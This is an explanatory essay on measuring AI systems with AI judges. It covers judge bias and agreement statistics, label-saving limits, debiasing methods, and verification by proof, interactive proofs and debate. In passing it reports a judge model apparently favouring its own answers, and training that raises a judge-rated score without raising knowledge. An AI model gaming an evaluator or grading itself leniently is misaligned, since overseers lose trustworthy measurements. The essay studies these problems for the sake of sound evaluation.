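# Measuring AI with AI judges: how proof, replication and adversarial review must scale as models improve

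## Delegated measurement and why it has become necessary

Delegated measurement means estimating how good an AI system is by having another AI system do some or all of the checking. The *generator* is the model whose outputs are being tested. The *judge* is a model that scores, ranks or accepts those outputs. *Ground truth* is the correct verdict on an output, reached by a method that people trust more than the judge, such as expert marking or running the code. A *proxy score* is the judge's verdict when it is used in place of the ground truth.

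For most of the history of machine learning, people supplied the ground truth directly. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, gives the example of fraud detection. Analysts label a set of transactions as honest or fraudulent, the model labels the same set, and the evaluator checks whether the labels match. This works when there are only a few possible outputs. But a chatbot asked to explain inflation to a five-year-old has too many good answers to list in advance, so a person or a model has to read each answer and judge it.

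### From a task to a published score

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, built a test that makes it easy to see how a judge's opinions become a score. They wrote 80 tasks by hand, each a question with a follow-up. One question asks for the value of 4x³ − 9x − 14 at x = 2, and its follow-up asks for an x that makes the expression zero. The chatbot's output is its answers to both turns. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, reads the answers and gives a verdict on each turn, a mark out of 10. The MT-Bench score is the average of the 160 marks. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and the open chatbot Vicuna-13B scored 6.39, and readers take this as support for the claim that GPT-3.5 is the better assistant.

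In this chain a model replaced a person only at the verdict, but models can take over the other steps too. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight models write 352 questions and propose answers. For some tasks, the verdict needs neither a person nor a model. For example, a program that should find the greatest common divisor of 15 and 20 is wrong if it doesn't return 5. Before the results can be averaged, someone has to decide which questions count, and in Marro and colleagues' protocol a panel of models can throw out a question as badly posed if the panel is unanimous.

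More can go wrong unnoticed in the claim than in any other part of a measurement. A benchmark stands in for performance in the world, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the test must therefore capture enough of the structure of real use to predict what happens there. A model can draft the claim as easily as it can grade an answer, but a fluent draft does nothing to meet that condition. Zheng and colleagues' own figures show how a claim could go wrong. They trained a small base model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 good conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The training had mostly taught the model a style that GPT-4 rates highly, so it would be a serious mistake to read the MT-Bench gain as a gain in knowledge.

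### From saving money to having no choice

In 2023 the motive for using AI judges was to save money and time. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and tested whether GPT-4 could replace it. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two chatbot answers was better. The figures usually quoted leave out ties: GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. When they included ties, and counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it reversed after the two answers swapped places, the rates on the first turn were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-4 still agreed with people as often as people agreed with one another, though people often disagreed.

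The practice spread fast. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building applications on language models, reported in 2023 that AI judges already did 58% of the evaluations on its platform (cited in Huyen).

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, think the use of model judges spread too fast. They find four assumptions behind it: that model judges are good proxies for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. Their best point, about the first assumption, is that agreement with people is only as useful as the people's labels, and researchers have collected those labels carelessly. In SummEval, a standard collection of rated summaries, annotators compared five summaries at once and rated fluency from 1 to 5. Later papers that used SummEval to validate model judges had the judge score summaries singly or in pairs,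 on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, sometimes with a new definition of fluency or none. The judge and the annotators were therefore answering different questions, which makes a high agreement rate between them hard to interpret.

All of this still assumes that a person could do the job if somebody paid enough. That assumption is now failing in places. Most people can tell when a first grader's sum is wrong, Huyen points out, and few can do it for mathematics at doctoral level. Marro and colleagues name the point at which the old way of testing stops registering real improvement the "post-comprehension regime", and they say it arrives when one or more of four conditions hold:

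- A1. People cannot reliably write questions at the frontier. A useful question has to defeat current models, have a definite answer and take reasonable effort to write. Research mathematicians reportedly needed months to produce the few hundred problems of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Making problems longer tends to add ambiguity faster than difficulty.
- A2. People cannot confirm the answer key. A model may propose a reference answer, but nobody can practically check it.
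- A3. People cannot assess whole answers. Certifying a 50-page proof may be out of reach even when checking one disputed step in it is not.
- A4. People cannot tell a hard question from a badly posed one. A problem may look hard because it needs a new idea, because it leaves something out, because the reader lacks the background, or because it has no solution, and sorting these out usually means nearly solving it.

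Marro and colleagues argue for these conditions; they do not measure how often each one holds. Nor do the four have to arrive together, as one recent case shows. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, it came as roughly 17 million lines of code. At a line a second, a person would need about 590 eight-hour days just to look at them. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that Alpöge himself does not yet understand all of the arguments. The question was no trouble at all: a human being wrote it in 1859, and it is neither ambiguous nor badly posed. Only the answer was beyond reading, which is A3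 more or less by itself. (Some of the bulk was padding. Within a week Alpöge's colleagues had a version of about 76,000 lines, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported, so length is a poor guide to how deep the reasoning goes.)

Marro and colleagues hold that under these conditions, letting models write the questions, the answers and the verdicts is necessary but not sufficient, because an answer key from a model gives the people who rely on it no independent reason to believe it.

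### Who checks the checker

If only a stronger model can check a model, the stronger model needs a still stronger one to check it, and no model is left to check the strongest. The checking therefore has to end with something that people can trust on other grounds.

A second circularity concerns independence, and it would remain even if the judge were perfectly able. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that the instruments of AI evaluation are part of the system they measure. Developers optimise for the tests, the results feed back into training, and the score improves whether or not the quality it is meant to measure does.

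The severity of the first problem depends on how strong the judge is at the task relative to the generator. The reassuring results of 2023 come mostly from judges stronger than the generators they graded. GPT-4 compared answers from six models, most of them plainly weaker than it, such as LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. Its agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference between the two models being compared widened. Agreement on such easy comparisons is weak evidence of how well a judge can grade the newest frontier model, for which a stronger judge may not exist.

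When the judge and generator are equally capable, often because they are the same model, whatever misled the generator may also mislead the judge. GPT-4 also marked its own answers, and its score of 8.99 was the highest in the table. Zheng and colleagues saw signs that GPT-4 favoured itself, since its win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were, but they had too little data to conclude that it was biased.

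A judge is weaker than the generator when a person evaluates a superhuman system, or when a laboratory grades its new model with last year's. Such judging can work only where checking an answer is easier than producing one. The *generation–verification gap* is how much easier checking is. A four-digit padlock has a wide gap. Someone without the code may have to try 10,000 combinations, while someone who has been given the code can check it with one tug. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* describes P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, as the question of whether problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve.

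Some tasks are hard to check. Huyen gives the example of a book summary, which a model can write in seconds, though a person may have to read the book to judge whether the summary is any good. Good prose makes bad work harder to spot. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, so readers could recognize bad work by its writing, but that AI has made this signal unreliable.

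Model judges make the same mistake. On ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, and the failures included elementary problems that it could solve when Zheng and colleagues posed them separately. Seeing the wrong answer had misled it. When it first worked out its own solution and then graded with that solution in view, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 and these figures are long out of date, but in general the size of the gap still depends on the checker and the method of checking, as well as on the task.

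### Proof, replication and adversarial review

Long before language models, scientists had methods for establishing results that no single person can vouch for. Each method catches a different kind of error.

A proof covers every case, including rare exceptions that a sample of tests would miss. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* gives the example of adding two even numbers. Trying a few pairs suggests that the sum is always even, and a proof shows why it must be. Human readers of proofs make mistakes and run out of time, so mathematicians now write some proofs in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel accepts or rejects every step. Marro and colleagues doubt that this helps much, since a formal proof too long to read forces people to trust the AI that wrote it. That seems too strong, because what people have to trust is the kernel,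 which is a fixed piece of code and works nothing like a language model. But Marro and colleagues are right that people also have to trust the specification, the precise statement of what the proof was supposed to show, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared the proved theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis before other programs checked the proof.

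Replication catches results that depend on luck, mistakes or undeclared choices of method. People also use the word for reruns, which repeat the same test, and rescores, which grade the same outputs again, but a replication in the proper sense reaches the result by separate means. Reruns and rescores matter for model judges because, as Huyen notes, the same judge with the same instructions can give different scores on different runs. They also expose drift. If an application's coherence score rose from 90% last month to 92% this month, the application may have improved, or a colleague may have fixed a typo in the judge's instructions. Grading last month's outputs with this month's judge would help tell which happened. Only a replication by separate means has a chance of finding an error that every run shares, because repeating the run repeats the error.

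In adversarial review, a critic, which may be a model, looks for an error and supports its claim with a witness: a counterexample, a failing test, or a step that does not follow. An adjudicator then decides on that one claim without having to judge the whole output. This catches specific mistakes that a general impression of quality misses, and it suits long outputs. Claude agents translated Bun, a JavaScript toolkit, from one programming language to another, completing 535,496 lines in about two days, with two adversarial reviews of each batch of changes, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. (Anthropic owns Bun, as Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*.) At first, nothing compiled. The agents had been working without the build tool, for speed, and it took roughly another 12 hours to clear some 1,600 compiler errors.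 The reviews had not replaced compilation, which is also not a sufficient check because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial review can miss errors. If a sound adjudicator upholds a witness against an answer, the answer is wrong. But an answer may still be wrong when no critic produces a witness, because other critics or a larger budget might have produced one.

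## What statistics says a model judge can establish

Proof, replication and adversarial review all take more work than asking a model for a verdict, so evaluators often try a quicker method first. A judge scores every output, experts mark a small sample, and the evaluator uses the sample to correct the judge's scores. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, this method reduces the expert marking needed by at most half. The theorem will still apply as models improve, provided its assumptions are met, but the most important assumption is hardest to meet at the frontier.

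### Agreement and bias

The theory covers tests in which every output passes or fails, such as whether an exam answer is right, a reply is safe, or one chatbot's answer beats another's. Three numbers describe how a judge's verdicts relate to the truth for a given generator. The generator's true score, b, is the share of its outputs that are good. The judge's true positive rate, p, is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its true negative rate, q, is the share of bad outputs it rejects.

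Judge bias is the average proxy score minus the average true score:

judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term is the share of outputs that are bad but accepted, which pushes the score up. The second is the share that are good but rejected, which pushes it down. The agreement rate is the share of outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the ground truth:

agreement rate = bp + (1 − b)q

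Suppose a generator with b = 0.9 produces 1,000 outputs, and a judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 grades them. The judge accepts 810 of the 900 good outputs and 40 of the 100 bad ones, so the generator's proxy score is 0.85. Its true score is 0.90, so the bias is −0.05. The judge is right about 810 good outputs and 60 bad ones, so the agreement rate is 0.87.

Both kinds of error lower the agreement rate, but they cancel out in the bias. Dorner and colleagues show that at an agreement rate of r, the bias can be anything from zero, if the errors balance, to 1 − r in either direction, if they all point the same way. One generator's score could therefore be too high by 1 − r and another's too low by the same amount, so the evaluator can be sure of their order only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 95% agreement, that is 10 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points,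 and guaranteeing the order of two models 2 points apart would take an agreement rate above 99% for each. The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench is enough to guarantee the order only if two generators are more than 30 points apart.

That is a worst case, and a judge with low agreement can still rank well. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct answer to 60% of the questions in MMLU and a random wrong answer to the rest. This judge preserved the ranking of models almost perfectly. The average proxy score equals (1 − q) + (p + q − 1)b. If p and q are the same for every generator, and the judge is better than chance, the score rises steadily with b, and the ranking is correct given enough questions. Rankings go wrong when the judge's error rates differ between generators.

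### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge marks answers to yes/no questions by comparing them with its own answers, which are right 80% of the time. Generators A and B are right on every question the judge gets right and on some others. A's true score is 85% and B's is 90%.

Both generators get credit on the 80% of questions that the judge answers correctly. On the other 20% the judge is wrong, so a generator gets credit only by making the same mistake. A is wrong on 15% of all questions, and because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, A's mistakes always match the judge's. A therefore receives 80 + 15 = 95%. B is wrong on only 10% and receives 90%. A perfect generator would receive 80%. Among generators of this kind, the better one always gets the lower mark, and asking more questions makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong order. The agreement rate is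 80% for both A and B, so comparing agreement rates would not reveal the problem.

Earlier research that Dorner and colleagues cite found that the assumption that a better model is right wherever a weaker one is mostly holds for real classifiers. With more than two options the effect is weaker, since two models can be wrong in different ways. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU, to mark the ten best models on the public leaderboard HELM in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

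### Correcting the judge with a few true labels

If the bias differs between generators, the evaluator has to estimate it for each one. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which works in three steps.

1. The judge scores a large number N of outputs. Say it scores 10,000 and accepts 85% of them.
2. Experts mark a small random sample of n outputs, which the judge scores as well. Say that of 200 outputs the experts accept 184 (92%) and the judge accepts 178 (89%). On this sample the judge's score is 3 points too low.
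3. The evaluator adds the difference to the judge's overall average, which gives 85 + 3 = 88%.

This estimate is right on average over many repetitions, however bad the judge, because the second step measures the judge's bias. But a bad judge makes the estimate less precise. When N is much larger than n, the variance of the estimate is close to the variance of the difference between true and proxy scores, divided by n. For the judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, that difference has a variance of 0.1275, while the true scores alone have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An evaluator with this judge would get a more precise estimate by ignoring its 10,000 verdicts and averaging the 200 expert marks.

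The remedy is to give the judge less weight. The same estimate can take the form

experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, 92 + (85 − 89) = 88%, and with λ = 0 it is the experts' average alone. The judge's verdicts help show whether the experts happened to get an easy sample. Here the judge accepted more of the sample than of the outputs in general, so the sample was probably a little easy, and the experts' average should come down somewhat.

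How far it should come down depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth. Write s for the true score of an output and t for its proxy score. With N large, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, t) + λ² Var(t)] / n

This is smallest at λ = Cov(s, t) / Var(t). Putting that value back in leaves Var(s)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between true and proxy scores. Experts alone would give Var(s)/n, so with the judge's help each expert label does the work of

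1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. For the judge in the example the best weight is 0.35, which moves the estimate from 92% to about 90.6%. The squared correlation is 0.176, and the saving is a factor of about 1.2. To bring the standard error down to one percentage point, the evaluator needs 900 expert labels without the judge and about 740 with it.

The formula no longer contains N, so ten million verdicts would save hardly more labels than ten thousand. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on variance, to prove that no unbiased estimator working from the same scores has a smaller variance than this one.

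Agreement is as poor a guide to the saving as it is to the bias. A judge that accepts 90% of outputs at random, without reading them, has zero bias and an 82% agreement rate on a generator with a true score of 90%, yet its verdicts are worthless. A better quick check is the average of p and q, which Dorner and colleagues call balanced agreement. It is 0.5 for the random judge, the value that indicates no information, and 0.75 for the judge in the worked example.

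### Why a weaker judge at best halves the labels

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the judge's agreement rate is at least one half but no higher than the generator's true score, so the judge is no better at judging than the generator is at the task. Under this assumption, ρ² is at most one half, so the saving is at most a factor of two.

For example, suppose the generator is right on 900 of 1,000 outputs and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. The most useful judge of this kind rejects all 100 bad outputs and mistakenly rejects 100 good ones, so a rejected output is as likely to be good as bad. If the judge's 100 mistakes are instead to accept every bad output, it accepts everything and its verdicts carry no information.

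The proof follows the same idea. Once b and the agreement rate are fixed, q determines p. Dorner and colleagues differentiate ρ² with respect to q and find that it is largest at either q = 0 or q = 1. At q = 0, where the judge accepts every bad output, ρ² never exceeds 1/9. At q = 1, where it catches every bad output, ρ² is largest when the judge is exactly as accurate as the generator, where it equals 1 − 1/(2b). The saving is then 2b, which is 1.8 for a generator that scores 90% and approaches 2 only as the generator's score approaches 100%.

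The limit is much lower for judges like the one in the yes/no example. When the generator correctly answers every question the judge does, and the judge accepts all of the generator's wrong answers, the saving cannot exceed a factor of 1.125. For A and B, the saving is about 1%.

Dorner and colleagues then measured the correlations on real benchmarks to see how close judges come to the limit. On MMLU, they used each judge model's own answers as the answer key. The best possible saving was often well below a factor of two, even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. It stayed below two except when the strongest models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge and the majority vote of experts as ground truth, the saving came close to two for some of the six chatbots but never reached it.

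Two refinements helped a little. The first is to have the judge give a probability that an answer is right instead of a yes or no, which consistently raised the saving on MMLU. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the saving slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge. The second is to divide the questions by subject, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the saving stayed below two in every subject. When the stronger Claude judged GPT-4, the saving exceeded two in 6 subjects.

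These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models they are. A more serious limitation is that the judge in the MMLU test answered the questions itself and never examined another model's reasoning, so judging was exactly as hard as the task. The test therefore shows little about tasks where checking is much easier than producing an answer.

### What a stronger judge changes

The limit rises as the judge becomes more accurate relative to the generator. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the generator, with ε at most 1, it can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge that makes a tenth as many mistakes as the generator could in principle reduce that number by a factor of 20.

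This is why a judge that works well today can stop being useful without getting any worse. Suppose a judge is wrong on 4% of any generator's outputs. If the generator is wrong on 40%, the saving is limited to a factor of 20. The limit falls to 4 for a later generator that is wrong on 8%, and to 2 for one that is wrong on 4%. To keep the saving constant, the judge's error rate has to fall as fast as the generator's, which is realistic only if judges improve too or the task has a wide generation–verification gap.

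The theorem also assumes that the evaluator draws the labelled outputs at random, treats the judge as a black box, and requires an unbiased estimate. Dropping any of these assumptions can help somewhat, but the most important one is that true labels exist. A judge makes each expert label more useful, so it doesn't help when there are none. If people cannot confirm the answer key or assess a whole answer, as in two of the conditions that Marro and colleagues describe, the evaluator cannot estimate the judge's bias or even measure the agreement rate.

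A partial shortage of labels also causes problems. If experts can check only short proofs, the correction reflects the judge's errors on those, and the judge may fail on long ones. Poor labels cause a similar problem. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any cheap evaluator, including crowdworkers, so replacing the judge with a crowd that is less accurate than the generator is subject to the same limit.

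### Corrections that model the judge's errors

The saving is small mostly because the evaluator has to learn the judge's error rates afresh for each generator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the evaluator knew p and q exactly, the saving would be 1 + (N/n)ρ², which grows without limit as the judge scores more outputs. In the worked example, with 100 expert labels and 10,000 verdicts from the judge, the saving would be a factor of about 19 instead of 1.2. Several recent methods try to recover part of that difference.

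One of them comes from medical statistics. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for model judges by solving the equation for the average proxy score:

b = (proxy score + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

For the worked example this gives (0.85 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, the true score. Because p and q describe the judge, the correction can remain valid when the calibration outputs differ from the test outputs, for example in their share of good answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) favours it for this reason.

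*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies two weaknesses. The first is that dividing by p + q − 1 magnifies every error when that denominator is small. A one-point error in the proxy score becomes two points when the denominator is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.1. The second is that reusing a judge's calibration from one generator on another assumes that p and q are the same for both. In the yes/no example, p is 80/85 and q is 0 for generator A. Applying those rates to B's proxy score of 90% gives B an estimated true score of 170%. That impossible result exposes the mistake, but a smaller difference between generators would produce a plausible wrong number. Since a new model may make new kinds of mistakes, relying on old calibration at the frontier without some fresh labels seems unsafe.

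*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different problem, certifying that a model's failure rate is below some tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 25%. If a model failed exactly that often, the judge in the worked example would flag 60% of the failures and 10% of the good outputs, which is 22.5% of all outputs. The evaluator therefore tests whether the judge flags clearly less than 22.5%. The margin has to allow for chance in the judge's verdicts and for uncertainty about p and q. With 10,000 verdicts and 100 expert-labelled outputs, 25 of them failures, chance in the verdicts contributes a standard error of about 0.4 points and uncertainty about p and q contributes about 3.6. To keep the risk of certifying a bad model near 5%, the evaluator should certify only if the judge flags fewer than about 16.6% of outputs.

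Such a test can be worse than having no judge. For a tolerance α and a true failure rate f, Feng and colleagues prove that with large samples the judge helps only if

(p + q − 1)² > [α²q(1 − q)/f + (1 − α)²p(1 − p)/(1 − f)] / [f(1 − f)]

For the same judge, a tolerance of 25% and a generator that fails 10% of the time, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is about 2.3. An evaluator would be more likely to certify this acceptable generator with the 100 expert labels alone. At a 20% failure rate, the right side would be about 0.9, so a safer generator requires a better judge.

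In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe replies, Feng and colleagues found that their test outperformed one using expert labels alone when the judge was good. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than their test, but neither came close to a test given the judge's exact error rates. The generators were small, such as Alpaca-7B, and most of the judges were larger, which is the favourable case. The guarantee also relies on approximations that weaken when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 1%, a sample of 100 labels contains about one failure, which is too few to estimate what share of failures the judge catches.

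Shen and colleagues address the uncertainty about p and q by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within bounds computed from the expert labels. If the judge caught 8 of 10 known failures, they would keep its detection rate between about 0.60 and 0.88. These bounds prevent a small, unlucky sample from producing an implausible estimate. On the same kinds of data, the method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that use the judge. When they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and set separate bounds for each group, the reduction reached about 30% with few labels, roughly what 1.4 times as many labels would achieve.

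The method is not guaranteed to be right on average, so the factor-of-two theorem does not strictly apply to it. If its bounds are fixed and wrong, they introduce a bias that more data cannot remove. When failures are rare, most of that bias comes from misestimating how often the judge flags good outputs. At a failure rate of 5%, an error in that estimate matters 19 times as much as an equal error in the estimated share of failures the judge catches. The method's gains are useful but far smaller than the factor of 19 that exact knowledge of p and q would bring in the worked example.

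### When the bias cannot be found at all

Many evaluators ask the judge only which of two answers is better, then try to remove its biases without true labels. If the judge seems to favor long answers, they add length to the statistical model as a separate cause of winning, fit the model to the verdicts, and report what remains as quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method cannot remove the judge's biases without true labels.

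In their model, an answer's strength is its quality plus c times its wordiness, where c is the size of the judge's preference for wordy answers. The chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference in strength. Suppose an answer that is one unit wordier than another beats it 73% of the time, which corresponds to a strength difference of 1. The wordier answer may be better by 1, with c = 0, or the two may be equally good, with c = 1. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, and adding more answers doesn't help, because each has its own unknown quality. The bias that the software reports therefore depends on its built-in assumption that quality and wordiness are unrelated.

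Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from four real judges. They measured how strongly the verdicts favoured one value of c over others in nats, a unit of statistical evidence. At 3 nats, the data are about 20 times as likely under one value as under another. The evidence was 0.0000 nats in all 48 sets and stayed there when they increased the number of comparisons 26 times.

Changing what the judge compares does help. When Xu and colleagues showed a judge terse and wordy versions of the same content, the versions were equal in quality by construction, so any preference had to come from the presentation. The evidence about c rose from 10.8 nats with 8 pieces of content to 172.7 with 40. This method detects a bias without true labels, but only a bias toward a feature that the evaluator can vary while holding quality fixed. It cannot expose a false belief that the judge shares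 with the generator or other judges.

Whether the usual correction helps depends on whether its assumption is true. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements and added wordiness at random, so it was unrelated to quality, as the correction assumes. For five cheap judges, correcting for wordiness raised the share of the five best answers they identified by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference for most of the stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, because they already found all five, though Xu and colleagues tested some of these judges on only one to three sets. On SummEval, where people tend to rate longer summaries higher, the correction removed real differences in quality from the scores, and the share fell from 52% to 43%.

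A few trusted labels can settle which situation an evaluator is in. Xu and colleagues propose applying the correction only if it agrees with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. In 60 sets of answers, this rule never applied the correction where it would have done harm, provided it had ten or more trusted comparisons. Sixty sets are too few to rule out harm, but they put the upper limit on the risk at 6%. The rule was cautious, applying the correction in only 59% of the cases where wordiness was irrelevant, even with 40 trusted comparisons.

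Evaluators can also tell the judge to ignore presentation, but that changes what it can measure. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, using answers that displayed citations. In close comparisons, GPT-5.5 preferred the slightly worse answer 50.5% of the time when that answer carried citations, and strict instructions to disregard citations reduced this to 0%. But some of these instructions also led judges to declare ties when human annotators had agreed on which answer was better supported. The judges still told right answers from wrong ones with at least 93% accuracy. Removing the citation display first and then comparing what was left recovered 96.5% to 100% of the lost distinctions. New instructions change the judge's values of p and q, so the evaluator needs new expert labels to estimate them.

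## What complexity theory says about checking a stronger system

The factor-of-two limit in the last section applies when the evaluator receives only a verdict from the judge. A checker can do much better if the system under test has to supply evidence, answer questions or face an opponent. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. Some of its results show how a very weak checker can verify the work of an arbitrarily strong machine.

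### Checking a product without multiplying

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The textbook way to multiply two 1000 × 1000 matrices, A and B, takes a thousand multiplications for each of the million entries in the result, or a billion in all. Suppose an untrusted machine returns a matrix C and claims that it is the product. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found a much cheaper way to test the claim:

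1. The checker picks a random list r of 1000 zeros and ones.
2. She multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the resulting list.
3. She multiplies C by r.
4. She accepts if the two calculations give the same list.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications, so one check takes three million and 20 checks take 60 million.

The lists always match if C is correct, but they may also match by luck if C is wrong. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the machine returns 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With r = (0, 1), they give (22, 50) and (22, 51), and the mismatch reveals it. Two of the four possible values of r, (0, 1) and (1, 1), reveal this error.

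If C is wrong, at least half of the lists expose the error. For example, if an entry in column 7 is wrong, flipping the seventh entry of any list r changes the difference between the two calculations in that row by the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero both before and after the flip. Each check therefore misses an error with probability at most one half, and 20 independent checks all miss it with probability at most one in 1,048,576.

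This bound holds however clever the machine is, as long as it commits to C before it learns r. The checker needs to know exactly what C is supposed to be, but not how the machine found it.

### Certificates and conversations

For some problems, the machine can provide a certificate, a short piece of evidence that its answer is right. One such problem is whether 8,633 has a factor other than 1 and itself. Finding a factor takes some searching, but anyone given the certificate 89 can confirm it with one division. The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a checker can verify in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

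Many claims have no known short certificate. For example, one good line of play doesn't prove that White can force a win from a given position in a board game, because Black might reply differently. Someone checking such a claim may still be able to settle it by asking questions.

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who must finish in polynomial time. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and separately Babai, developed the idea in the 1980s. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives two conditions for such a proof. *Completeness* means the verifier almost certainly accepts a true claim if both sides follow the rules. *Soundness* means the verifier almost certainly rejects a false claim, whatever the prover does.

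Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to her, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who sees two colours is always right. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

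In 1992 Shamir published a proof that conversations of this kind can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The method converts a logical claim into a polynomial, writing 1 for true, 0 for false, xy for "x and y" and 1 − x for "not x". The verifier can then test the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of degree 20 in one variable agree at 20 points at most. If the prover lies about one and the verifier tests it at a point chosen at random from a million, the chance of missing the lie is at most one in 50,000.

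### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum applied interactive proofs to machine learning in 2024. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes their *self-proving models* as giving an answer and then proving to a verifier that the answer is correct. A benchmark score measures only average accuracy, so a user of a model that is right 99% of the time can't tell from the score whether a particular answer is among the 1% that are wrong.

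For example, such a proof could show that 5 is the greatest common divisor of 15 and 20. The model answers 5 and adds that 5 = 20 − 15. The verifier checks that 5 divides both numbers. She then notes that any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 5.

Soundness is the stronger of the two guarantees. It holds for every question and every model, so even a badly trained or deceptive model can almost never get a wrong answer accepted. In the notation of the previous section, the verifier's true negative rate q is almost exactly 1. Completeness holds only on average over some distribution of questions, because training may not teach the model to prove every answer it gets right. The share of answers that the model proves can therefore understate its true score but can hardly overstate it, and the evaluator needs no expert labels to know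 this.

Amit and colleagues' approach works only for computations that already have an interactive proof, which excludes much of what people want from AI. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts a legal contract. Whether a clause is sound is a matter of human judgement, so the only way to find out is to ask someone. Complexity theorists call a source of answers that nobody can look inside an *oracle*, and Shamir's theorem is false in general for computations that consult one. The theorem's proof would require a lawyer to evaluate a polynomial version of her own judgement at points such as x = 5, when she can only give opinions on actual clauses.

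### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second prover to get around this. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and the game is zero-sum.

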